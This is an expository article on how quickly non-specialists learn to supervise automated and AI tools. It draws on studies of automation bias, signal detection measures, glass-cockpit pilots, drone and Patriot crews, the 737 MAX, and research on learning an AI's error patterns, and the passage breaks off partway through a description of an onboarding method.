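# How quickly non-specialists can learn to supervise unfamiliar AI systems

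## What a supervisor has to learn, and how it is measured

A person supervising an automated system sets its task, watches it work, and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers have studied this since the 1960s under the name supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* described as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. For example, an airline pilot supervises an autopilot, a radiologist supervises a program that flags suspected bleeding on head scans, and a recruiter supervises software that ranks applicants.

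A supervisor is anyone who monitors an automated tool and can correct, reject or stop what it does. Most supervisors had no part in building the tool, and some know little about the work it does. European law already requires organisations to train the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research and found the benefits of such training inconsistent. Part of the difficulty is that supervising requires several abilities, which people may learn at different speeds.

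### Five things to acquire

Sheridan, in *Automation*, divided the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Someone who inherits a finished tool does little of the planning and programming. What is left for a newcomer to acquire comes to five things:

- running the tool, which means starting it, choosing its settings, giving it suitable inputs and reading its display;
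- knowing its error pattern, the kinds of case on which this particular tool tends to be wrong;
- continuing to check, including after a long stretch in which the tool has made no mistakes;
- judging the output, or deciding whether the result now on the screen is right;
- taking over, by stopping the tool, correcting its result or finishing the work by other means while there is still time.

A clerk who learns the menus of a new program in an afternoon can run it but may not know when it fails. Even experienced users who know exactly when it fails may have stopped watching for failures.

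Practitioners consider some of these abilities more important than others. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 American soldiers who operated, taught or evaluated the Patriot missile-defence system, and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission. The soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works highest, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8, and accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought second lowest, at 3.0. The warrant officers who specialise in the system worried more about uncritical acceptance than the others did, though the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. These rankings are opinions, and the experiments on students described below suggest that uncritical acceptance should have ranked higher.

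The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight of AI effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguishes three levels of ambition. At the lowest level, handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. At the next, error detection, the person must notice that an output is inadequate and decide whether to override it. At the highest, synergy, the person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, so that human and machine together do better than either would alone.

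Some of what these frameworks require is outside the learner's control. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information reaches the supervisor, whether the supervisor notices it and interprets it correctly, whether the supervisor has the authority and skill to act, and whether any workable intervention exists. Sterz and colleagues add that the supervisor needs fitting intentions. Training can improve noticing, interpreting and acting, but it cannot help a radiologist who never sees the original scan or a recruiter whose manager has forbidden exceptions. If a study finds no benefit from training in such a setting, the cause may be how the job is designed.

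### Three kinds of non-specialist

A *non-specialist* may be new to the tool, the subject, or both. A radiologist in her first week with a scan-reading program is new to the tool. She can judge each scan herself but does not know where the program makes mistakes. An auditor who has tested many AI systems and now joins a hospital is new to the subject. He knows how such systems tend to fail but cannot read a scan. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the same division among working overseers, who are usually either domain experts or oversight experts trained in detecting AI failures. A newly hired assistant with neither background is new to both, and has to learn what a correct result looks like and how the tool's results differ from it.

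The distinction matters for every figure on training time. A radiologist may be able to learn the program's weak points in two hours, but a hospital could infer nothing about the assistant from that result.

### The errors supervisors make

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of mistake people make when working with an automated aid. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the tool raised no alarm. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, either without checking it against other information or despite what that information shows.

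Her first experiment shows how common both can be among people who are new to the tool and the task. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying job on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. After two five-minute practice runs with feedback, everyone worked through 100 events, and on six of these the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

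The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against about 84 for the unaided students. Judging by correct responses alone would suggest that the aid had made them more competent. They were more competent at using the tool, but as supervisors they failed to catch a large share of its mistakes.

The habits behind such errors are called complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking a tool less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is the tendency to let a tool's output replace one's own examination of the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency appears when other manual tasks compete for the operator's attention. Skitka's students were in that position, since they had to follow a target by joystick throughout.

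### Why confidence and speed are poor measures

Asking people whether they can supervise a tool is easy, but their answers are a poor guide. Kahneman and Klein came from opposing camps in the study of professional judgment, one sceptical of experts and the other admiring, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that confidence does not reliably indicate accuracy. People feel sure when the information they have is coherent, even if it is poor. Kahneman gave the example of his work as a young psychologist assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. He felt certain that he understood each candidate, and still felt that way after statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

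Stated distrust is not a reliable measure either. The students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Speed is also a misleading measure because a person can save time by examining less. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants who received a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. The faster group was no more accurate, and it accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people working without AI did.

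### Catch rate, false rejection rate and discrimination

A supervisor's performance can be usefully measured only on cases where the examiner knows whether the tool was right. The catch rate is the share of the tool's errors that the supervisor detects, and the false rejection rate is the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly rejects. Both are needed, since a person who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The percentage of correct decisions is also misleading when errors are rare. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a supervisor who approves everything unread scores 98%.

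Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling a signal from background noise, offers a way to combine the two proportions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The signal in this case is an error by the tool. Each output gives the supervisor some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for wrong outputs than for right ones, and the supervisor rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The distance between the two averages is called discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"):

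d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means the supervisor rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, as someone tossing a coin would. The usual formula assumes that impressions of right and wrong outputs are equally spread out. A companion measure, the criterion c, locates the supervisor's threshold for rejecting an output. It equals −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)], and a lower value means the supervisor rejects on weaker evidence.

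Suppose a learner begins a course catching 80% of the tool's errors and wrongly rejecting 10% of its correct work. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. By the end she catches 90% and wrongly rejects 20%, so her d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84), still about 2.12. She has become stricter without getting better at distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones. The table compares her with a learner who has improved, and applies the rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

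| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 16 | 98 |
| After, stricter only | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 18 | 196 |
| After, better discrimination | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 | 18 | 98 |

Becoming stricter can be the right choice where a missed error could kill someone, because catching two more errors may justify 98 needless rejections. But a warning to be careful might make people just as strict in a minute, so the catch rate of a course's graduates is not enough to show that the course did more than make them stricter.

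Benk and Miller found that discrimination and the threshold changed separately. Their participants did ten trials with feedback and then ten without. Discrimination rose in every group, but the threshold fell only among people who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but the recommendations shifted their thresholds just as much. A "hit" in this experiment was a correctly spotted theme, not a caught AI error, so the result applies to supervision only by analogy.

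The measure also has practical limits. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard methods of calculation, but no method can estimate d′ well from only a few errors. A learner who catches six out of six has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, and missing one would lower the rate to 83%. Supervisory competence is the measured ability to catch a tool's errors without rejecting much of its correct work, and to act on the errors caught. d′ does not measure how well a learner acts on errors by taking over, so that needs a separate test.

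### The learning curve and the need for feedback

Skill at most tasks improves quickly at first and then levels off. Psychologists often describe the curve with a power function, in which every doubling of practice removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If a new supervisor misses half of a tool's errors after ten practice cases, and each doubling cuts the misses by a fifth, the miss rate falls to 40% after 20 cases, 32% after 40, 26% after 80 and 20% after 160. The first ten additional cases lower the miss rate by ten percentage points, while the last eighty lower it by only about five. A plateau is the point after which more practice of the same kind helps little, though a different kind of practice, such as working on more unusual cases, may still help.

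The learning curve flattens sooner when there is less to recognise. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice and hold 50,000 to 100,000 patterns in memory, whereas a child needs far fewer than thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. Learning to recognise a tool's three conspicuous weaknesses should be closer to the child's task.

None of this is learned through exposure alone. According to Kahneman and Klein, skilled judgment develops only where the environment contains reliable cues and the learner gets prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise depends on specifiable conditions like these. Neonatal intensive care can meet them. Some nurses there learned to recognise dangerous infections in infants before the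 blood tests came back positive, and the tests then showed whether they had been right. Where feedback is misleading, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions of which patients would develop typhoid came true because he infected them himself, by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

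Supervisors seldom get good feedback, because three of their four possible decisions usually have no visible consequence. When a supervisor approves a correct output, nothing happens. When she approves a wrong one, she seldom sees the consequences, because the patient with the missed bleed goes to another hospital a week later, and the good applicant whom the software ranked last finds another job. If she rejects a correct output, her own version goes forward and nobody learns that the tool's was fine. She is likely to get confirmation only when she rejects a real error. Since a good tool rarely makes errors, her daily experience suggests that approval does no harm. In Skitka's simulation, too, a gauge that nobody responded to returned to a safe reading after ten seconds, so a student who had missed it saw a normal screen.

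Years on the job may therefore add very little to a supervisor's catch rate, even if she is an expert in the subject. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are commonly skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. A physician gets feedback on her own diagnoses but perhaps none on her approvals of a program's diagnoses. Trainers can provide this missing feedback with seeded failures, which are errors they deliberately put into a tool's output. Because they know where the errors are, they can immediately tell the learner which ones she missed.

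## Learning to run the tool: timetables from aviation and air defence

Of the five abilities, running the tool is the one whose learning time is easiest to estimate, because airlines and armed forces have taught it in organised courses for decades. Studies of their trainees also show how much people can fail to understand about a complex system even when they can run it. Airline pilots who move to a new aircraft already know how to fly, so only the tool is new to them, while recruits to drone and missile crews are usually new to both the tool and the subject.

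### Airline pilots in computerised cockpits

In the 1980s aircraft makers began to replace dials with computer-driven screens, an arrangement pilots call a glass cockpit. Much of the new equipment serves the flight management system, a computer that can fly an aircraft along a whole route. Pilots type the route into a keyboard unit or dial single targets, such as an altitude or a heading, into a separate panel. They then choose a mode, which determines which targets the autopilot follows and how. The system also changes some modes on its own, such as when the aircraft reaches its target altitude or its speed leaves the safe range. So pilots have to keep track of what the system is doing as well as instruct it.

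Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines over three years. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, highlighted his finding that, among pilots with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that its flight management system had modes and features they did not understand.

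Pilots feel at ease much sooner than that. Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999) reports a study in which Wiener and two colleagues followed Continental Airlines pilots through their move to the 757, which for most of them was their first glass cockpit. The study surveyed 147 pilots on the first day of training, 102 of them again three to four months after training, and 99 after about a year of airline service. Some of those who dropped out had left the 757 because they disliked its schedules. At the one-year survey, 97% felt comfortable in the aircraft. Almost half reported that this had taken two months or less, and very few had needed more than six. Wiener's earlier field studies had put the turning point at about a year, and the researchers credited the improvement to a good training programme. They were unable to compare the pilots' answers with training records as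 planned, so the study did not measure how well the pilots managed the system.

A Boeing study found slower learning. According to FlightGlobal, 63% of the pilots in the study felt they struggled with a new aircraft's flight management system until they had flown the aircraft in airline service for three to six months. More than 40% said they got most of their training on the system while flying passengers. Both results can be right because the Continental pilots rated their comfort with the whole aircraft, while the Boeing study asked about the flight management system.

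### What the pilots did not understand

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire about automation surprises to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. The 135 who replied had an average of 944 hours on the aircraft. Two thirds of them said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots with strong complaints may have been more likely to reply.

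The gaps shrank with experience. Among pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 28% disagreed that there were features they did not understand, compared with 67% of those with more. American rules limit airline pilots to 1,000 flying hours a year, so the more experienced group had flown the aircraft for over a year, and a third of them still would not say that they understood all of it. Previous experience of another glass cockpit seems to have helped too. Among pilots with it, 11% reported such gaps, compared with 54% of those without, although the first group had just 19 members.

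Many of the surprises involved vertical navigation, a mode that calculates a climb or descent and then flies it. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots did so but did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent should begin, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why. The computer then put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, and the aircraft reached its maximum speed. Another 28 reports described modes that had changed without any command from the pilot.

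Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn the aircraft over seven three-hour simulator sessions. With few exceptions, trouble with the basics, such as entering data in the right format or finding the right page, disappeared after the fourth session, or about twelve hours. In the last three sessions, the crews' errors and questions concerned how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might be able to describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal takeoff but not apply that knowledge when he had to abandon one. Six of the ten crews paired a pilot who knew glass cockpits with one who did not, which slowed both down. The pilot who knew them had to wait while the newcomer learned the basics, and the newcomer sometimes kept questions to himself to avoid delaying the session.

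Their third study tested whether airline experience closes these gaps. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers set tasks, introduced failures and asked questions. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the twenty had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up an approach.

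The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. The researchers asked all 20 how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, and 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which at that speed pushes the levers forward again after the pilot has pulled them back. Of the four who named the step at once, one did not know why it was necessary. Later the researchers switched off the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that the guidance had disappeared from the display, even though they were looking directly at it.

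Experience made a clear difference on only a few items:

| Pilots who had difficulty | Finishing training (of 6) | Experienced (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the navigation mode to follow a track away from a radio beacon | 6 | 7 |
| Predicting what the system does if the climb is too steep | 6 | 5 |
| Programming a descent to avoid traffic | 5 | 0 |
| Remembering to engage a mode after entering new targets | 5 | 2 |

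A thousand hours had made the experienced pilots much more reliable at programming the system. They had no large advantage over the trainees on the abandoned takeoff or most other questions about the system's behaviour, although a group of six is too small to reveal a modest one.

Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots stop learning because they can work around what they do not understand. Pilots settle on a few familiar modes, avoid the rest, and gradually lose the incentive to learn more. Sarter and Woods also blame the cockpit's displays, which spread information about the system over several screens and pages. Closing some of the gap may therefore require better displays instead of longer training.

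### Drone operators with no flying background

The American armed services have disagreed about how much flying experience a drone operator needs. Weeks (2000), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator Qualifications*, found that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps let enlisted personnel with no flying experience control their Hunter and Pioneer drones. For its Predator, the Air Force accepted only pilots, or navigators who held a commercial pilot's licence with an instrument rating. The difference came largely from airspace rules. The Hunter and Pioneer could stay in restricted airspace, while the Predator flew at altitudes where federal guidelines required an instrument-rated pilot. Weeks recommended research into the skills operators need, so that such requirements would have some empirical basis.

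By 2008 the Air Force was short of drone pilots, and it began testing whether officers from other careers, such as communications and security, could learn the job. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* (2010) describes the course. Students first flew small aircraft for about six weeks. They then spent ten weeks on instrument flying, including 36 missions in a training-aircraft simulator, and a month on sensors, weapons and mission planning. After that, they learned to operate the Predator or the larger Reaper, which could take several more months.

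The planners expected 15 weeks of classes but ended up with 22. After the first two groups finished, the planners lengthened the flight phase by two weeks and raised the time in real aircraft from 18 to 37 hours, because students needed more practice at keeping track of a situation in three dimensions. The course was still about half as long as standard pilot training, which takes a year.

All the students were passing, though some found the course difficult, and some graduates were already flying drones in combat. But only five classes of about ten people had started the course, and a few of the students had been navigators and were already familiar with cockpits. An Air Force official said it was too early to attach significance to the first findings on the graduates' performance. A 100% pass rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how strict the tests were.

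Trained pilots also needed extra lessons. Those who went straight from the standard pilot course to drones had never served in a combat aircraft, so they lacked basic knowledge of combat planning. The Air Force created the month of training on sensors and mission planning to fill that gap, and the newcomers took it alongside the pilots.

Blitch (2012), in *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*, taught 20 university students basic manoeuvres on a Predator simulator in three blocks of practice. Half had help from an autopilot during the middle block. All then had to land the aircraft unaided, a task they had not practised, and those who had used the autopilot did worse. In an earlier experiment with a simulated orange-juice plant, automation gave beginners a head start that disappeared as they practised. Withdrawing the help gradually did not prevent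 a drop in performance once it was gone. Both experiments measured how well people did the work themselves, and neither tested whether they could spot the automation's mistakes.

### Patriot missile crews

The Patriot system can select and engage targets by itself while its operators monitor it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that the system shot down ballistic missiles in this mode in both Gulf wars, but also fired on friendly forces unacceptably often, particularly in 2003, because it had misclassified what it was tracking. The general in command at Fort Bliss, a centre of Patriot training, was alarmed by what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate.

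Hawley's group spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) concluded that the Army had trained its operators for the wrong kind of work. An Army board of inquiry had also criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgment.

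Drills suit jobs with a fixed sequence of steps, such as setting up the equipment, but in an air battle the operator has to decide from the evidence what to do next. The Army taught both in much the same way and judged trainees on one task at a time. Hawley and colleagues warned that a trainee could meet the standard for every task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. Much of the later practice in the units was also not closely supervised, so operators seldom learned why a decision had been good or bad.

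The group compared the time that American crews spent in training with two other cases:

| Job | Time to qualify | What it consisted of |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | Four months of courses, then as little as four months on the job |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as four months on the job |
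| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with junior posts and extensive simulator practice |
| US en-route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy, then an apprenticeship of two to three years |

The American Patriot figures are estimates from experts the researchers consulted. Hawley and colleagues point out that general research on expertise also suggests at least two years, or 5,000 hours of practice, for a complex skill, though they do not claim that the Israelis or the controllers have found the right length of training. Their evidence for a longer course is weak, because they had no figures on whether Israeli crews made fewer mistakes, and an officer who takes 31 months to qualify spends much of that time in junior posts. Another year of drills would also have changed little if the main fault was the kind of practice.

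Hawley and colleagues also suspected that automation slows learning. It filters the information that reaches the operator, so beginners have less chance to learn which signs go with which kinds of aircraft. They left open whether trainees should start on less automated equipment.

### A course with a part missing: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 model could switch to it without simulator training. Instead they took a course of about two hours on a computer or tablet. Neither the course nor the pilots' manual explained MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was dangerously high. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered the software. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

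Boeing had assumed that pilots could deal with an MCAS failure without knowing about the software. It would look to them like a runaway stabiliser, in which part of the tail moves without a command, and 737 pilots already had a procedure for that. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's tests of this assumption had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The procedure had worked the day before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser. But crews had to recognise the problem amid several alarms, and nobody had taught them that this failure existed. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin after the first crash, but the Ethiopian crew still could not recover. When American regulators let the MAX fly again in November 2020, they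 required simulator training that covered MCAS.

An omission like this makes any figure for training time misleading, because more hours on the same course cannot teach what the course leaves out. Suppose a course covers the kinds of failure behind 80% of a tool's errors, and its graduates catch 90% of these but only 20% of the rest. Their overall catch rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%. If doubling the practice raises the 90% to 95%, the overall rate rises only to 80%. Adding one lesson that raises the 20% to 70% instead would bring it to 86%. An examiner who tests only what the course covered would record a catch rate of 90% and might never discover the gap. An average can also hide how serious the missed failures are. MCAS failures, for example, were rare, but each could destroy an aircraft.

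### How far the timetables can be trusted

In both the airline and Patriot cases, trainers judged progress mainly by whether people could carry out standard tasks, and most trainees did well within months. The weakness of this approach showed when researchers staged an unusual event or an accident happened, revealing gaps in what trainees had learned. The MAX course had the same weakness in a more extreme form, since it was short because Boeing expected pilots to have so little new to learn. The drone trial may or may not fit the pattern, because nobody had yet reported how its graduates handled failures.

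It is harder to tell what would have closed the gaps. Of these studies, only Blitch's experiment assigned similar people to different kinds or amounts of training. The experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had more flying hours of every kind than the trainees, so their advantage at programming the system may not have come entirely from time in a glass cockpit. Hawley's group began with a system that had shot at its own side, and did not compare the crews involved with crews that had handled similar cases correctly. The friendly-fire incidents also had technical causes, and nobody knows how many of the incidents better training would have prevented.

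None of the cases gives a catch rate or a false rejection rate either. The closest figure is that 16 of 20 pilots forgot the automatic throttle, but they were describing what they would do, without the time pressure of a moving aircraft. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back. No one recorded how often Patriot operators overrode the system when it was right.

Time in the job is also a poor measure of practice, because some tasks rarely come up. A pilot may fly for a year, changing modes on every trip, and never have to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots.

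## Learning where the tool fails

A supervisor also learns a tool's error pattern more slowly when errors are rare. Unless she is taught the pattern, she has to work it out from the errors she sees. A good tool makes few errors, and she will miss some of them.

### Waiting for errors

Suppose a tool gets 1% of its outputs wrong and each error is independent of the others. The first error takes 100 outputs to appear on average, but about 37% of new supervisors (0.99¹⁰⁰) would see no error in their first 100. A supervisor would have to review 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

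A single error reveals little about the pattern. Suppose the tool makes five kinds of error, all equally common. The first error is always of a new kind. After that, the chance that the next error is of a new kind is four in five, then three in five once she has met two kinds, and so on. The average number of errors she needs to meet all five kinds is:

5/5 + 5/4 + 5/3 + 5/2 + 5/1 ≈ 11.4

At one error per 100 outputs, a supervisor who notices every error needs to review about 1,140 outputs to see each kind once. A supervisor who notices only half of the errors needs about 2,280, which takes about nine weeks at 50 outputs per working day.

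Real tools can be harder or easier to learn than this. Some kinds of error are much rarer than others, and a kind that makes up 2% of the errors appears only once in 5,000 outputs on average. But errors can also come in clusters, and similar errors are easier to recognise when they come close together than when they are spread over a year. For example, a scan-reading program that fails on images from one machine may fail several times on the day the hospital installs that machine.

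### Noticing errors

People who cannot judge an AI system's output themselves may notice hardly any errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people adjust to the reliability of a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with the model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested how readily the students still followed its advice.

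When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed the model that had always misled them no less readily than the one that had always helped them.

The questions were so hard that a separate group, choosing between two answers, got only 47% right in a trial run. The main study's participants were therefore in effect new to the subject as well as the tool. A subject expert might do better. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies of human advisers in which people sometimes adjusted without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. They also found that people relied heavily on the model from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that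 it was wrong. A new supervisor who happens to see no errors in her first 100 outputs will therefore probably trust the tool too much.

### How simple and consistent the pattern has to be

Even with feedback on every output, people learn some error patterns much faster than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with an online game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. Players could accept the label or press a button that always gave the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. The game set the true labels at random, so players could learn when to distrust Marvin but not how to inspect the objects themselves.

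In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a red one, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its answers on small blue ones. After more losses, she overrode those too. She made another mistake on a red one before settling on the right rule, which was to override all small circles, whatever their colour. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45. In a companion experiment, Marvin was wrong a fifth of the time. At that rate, 45 rounds would contain about nine errors, while a tool that is wrong 1% of the time would need about 900 outputs to produce as many.

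Simple failure patterns were easier to learn. Players earned more when Marvin failed on a single combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider.

An inconsistent pattern could prevent learning almost entirely. In three versions of the game, Marvin erred only inside the pattern, on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects there. In all three, the share of players making the best choice rose towards 100% over the rounds. The 85% and 70% versions made players too suspicious, however, and in many rounds of the 70% version, Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players accepted its label. In a fourth version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it, and the share of players making the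 best choice stayed close to 50% throughout.

The payoffs may explain this. In the fourth version, accepting labels outside the pattern was still the better choice, but it earned an average of only 1 cent per object (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4. A player who had found the right rule would still lose 16 cents on about one in seven of the labels she accepted, and could easily conclude that the rule was wrong.

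Many real tools probably resemble the fourth version. As Bansal and colleagues point out, a tool may use information that the supervisor cannot see, so two cases that look the same to her can have different results. Real supervisors also rarely get feedback on every decision. The published results also make players look better than they were, because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. There is little evidence on other kinds of pattern, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared them.

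People who work out the pattern in an AI's failures can sometimes prevent errors as well as catch them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted failures in an AI that played a battle game. One failure made the AI stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this rule could prevent the failure by luring enemies out of that corner. The researchers suggested that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable but less predictable one.

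### When an update changes the pattern

An update can invalidate what a supervisor has learned about a tool. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases an update that raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients. If the doctor still trusts it on those patients, she may make worse decisions about some of them than she did before the update.

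Players of the Marvin game completed 150 rounds, and an update after the 75th raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares afterwards. These players earned more than they would have with the old version. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. They earned less, even though Marvin was now more accurate, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

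To measure how disruptive an update is, Bansal and colleagues calculate a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would default and whether a hospital patient would die, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more examples predicted better, but their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Most updates probably change a tool less than a 25-fold increase in data does. The researchers also found that developers can reduce the problem by penalizing new errors during training, and that a modest improvement in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly.

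The timing of updates therefore matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a supervisor who checked 50 outputs a day and missed none of the errors would still need about 23 working days to see all five kinds. If the developer changed the error pattern every month, she would have to start again just as she finished.

### Teaching the pattern directly

A trainer who knows where a tool fails can help people learn the pattern sooner by teaching it to them. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tested this with a simulated AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. It was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty online workers went through nine examples that an algorithm had selected to show the AI's strengths and weaknesses. After each example, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, compared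 two contrasting examples, and wrote down what they had learned. They then got 15 new questions and could either answer each one themselves or let the AI answer it, without seeing the AI's answer first.

Only 25 of the 50 people in the taught group wrote lessons that identified the right topics. Those 25 scored about 63 out of 100 on the test, compared with about 54 for the others, although people who write accurate lessons may also be more careful. Even they sometimes ignored their own advice and let the AI answer on topics where it failed. The taught group as a whole scored about the same as a group that received no lessons. The untaught group had an advantage, though, because it could see the AI's answers before deciding whether to use them.

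Since half of the learners had failed to describe the pattern, the next version of the method supplied the descriptions. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built the lessons as follows:

1. They recorded how people did the task alone, and when people who had the AI chose to rely on it.
2. A program arranged the examples so that similar ones were close together. It then searched for regions where people relied on the AI but would have done better alone, or the reverse. A region had to be large enough to be worth teaching, and following the advice for it had to improve results by a minimum amount.
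3. A language model described each region in words, using examples from inside and outside it. The program then looked for examples that the description did not fit and asked for a better one. In one case, this changed a description of highways at night into one of uncongested highways at night, because the first version had not mentioned the lack of cars.
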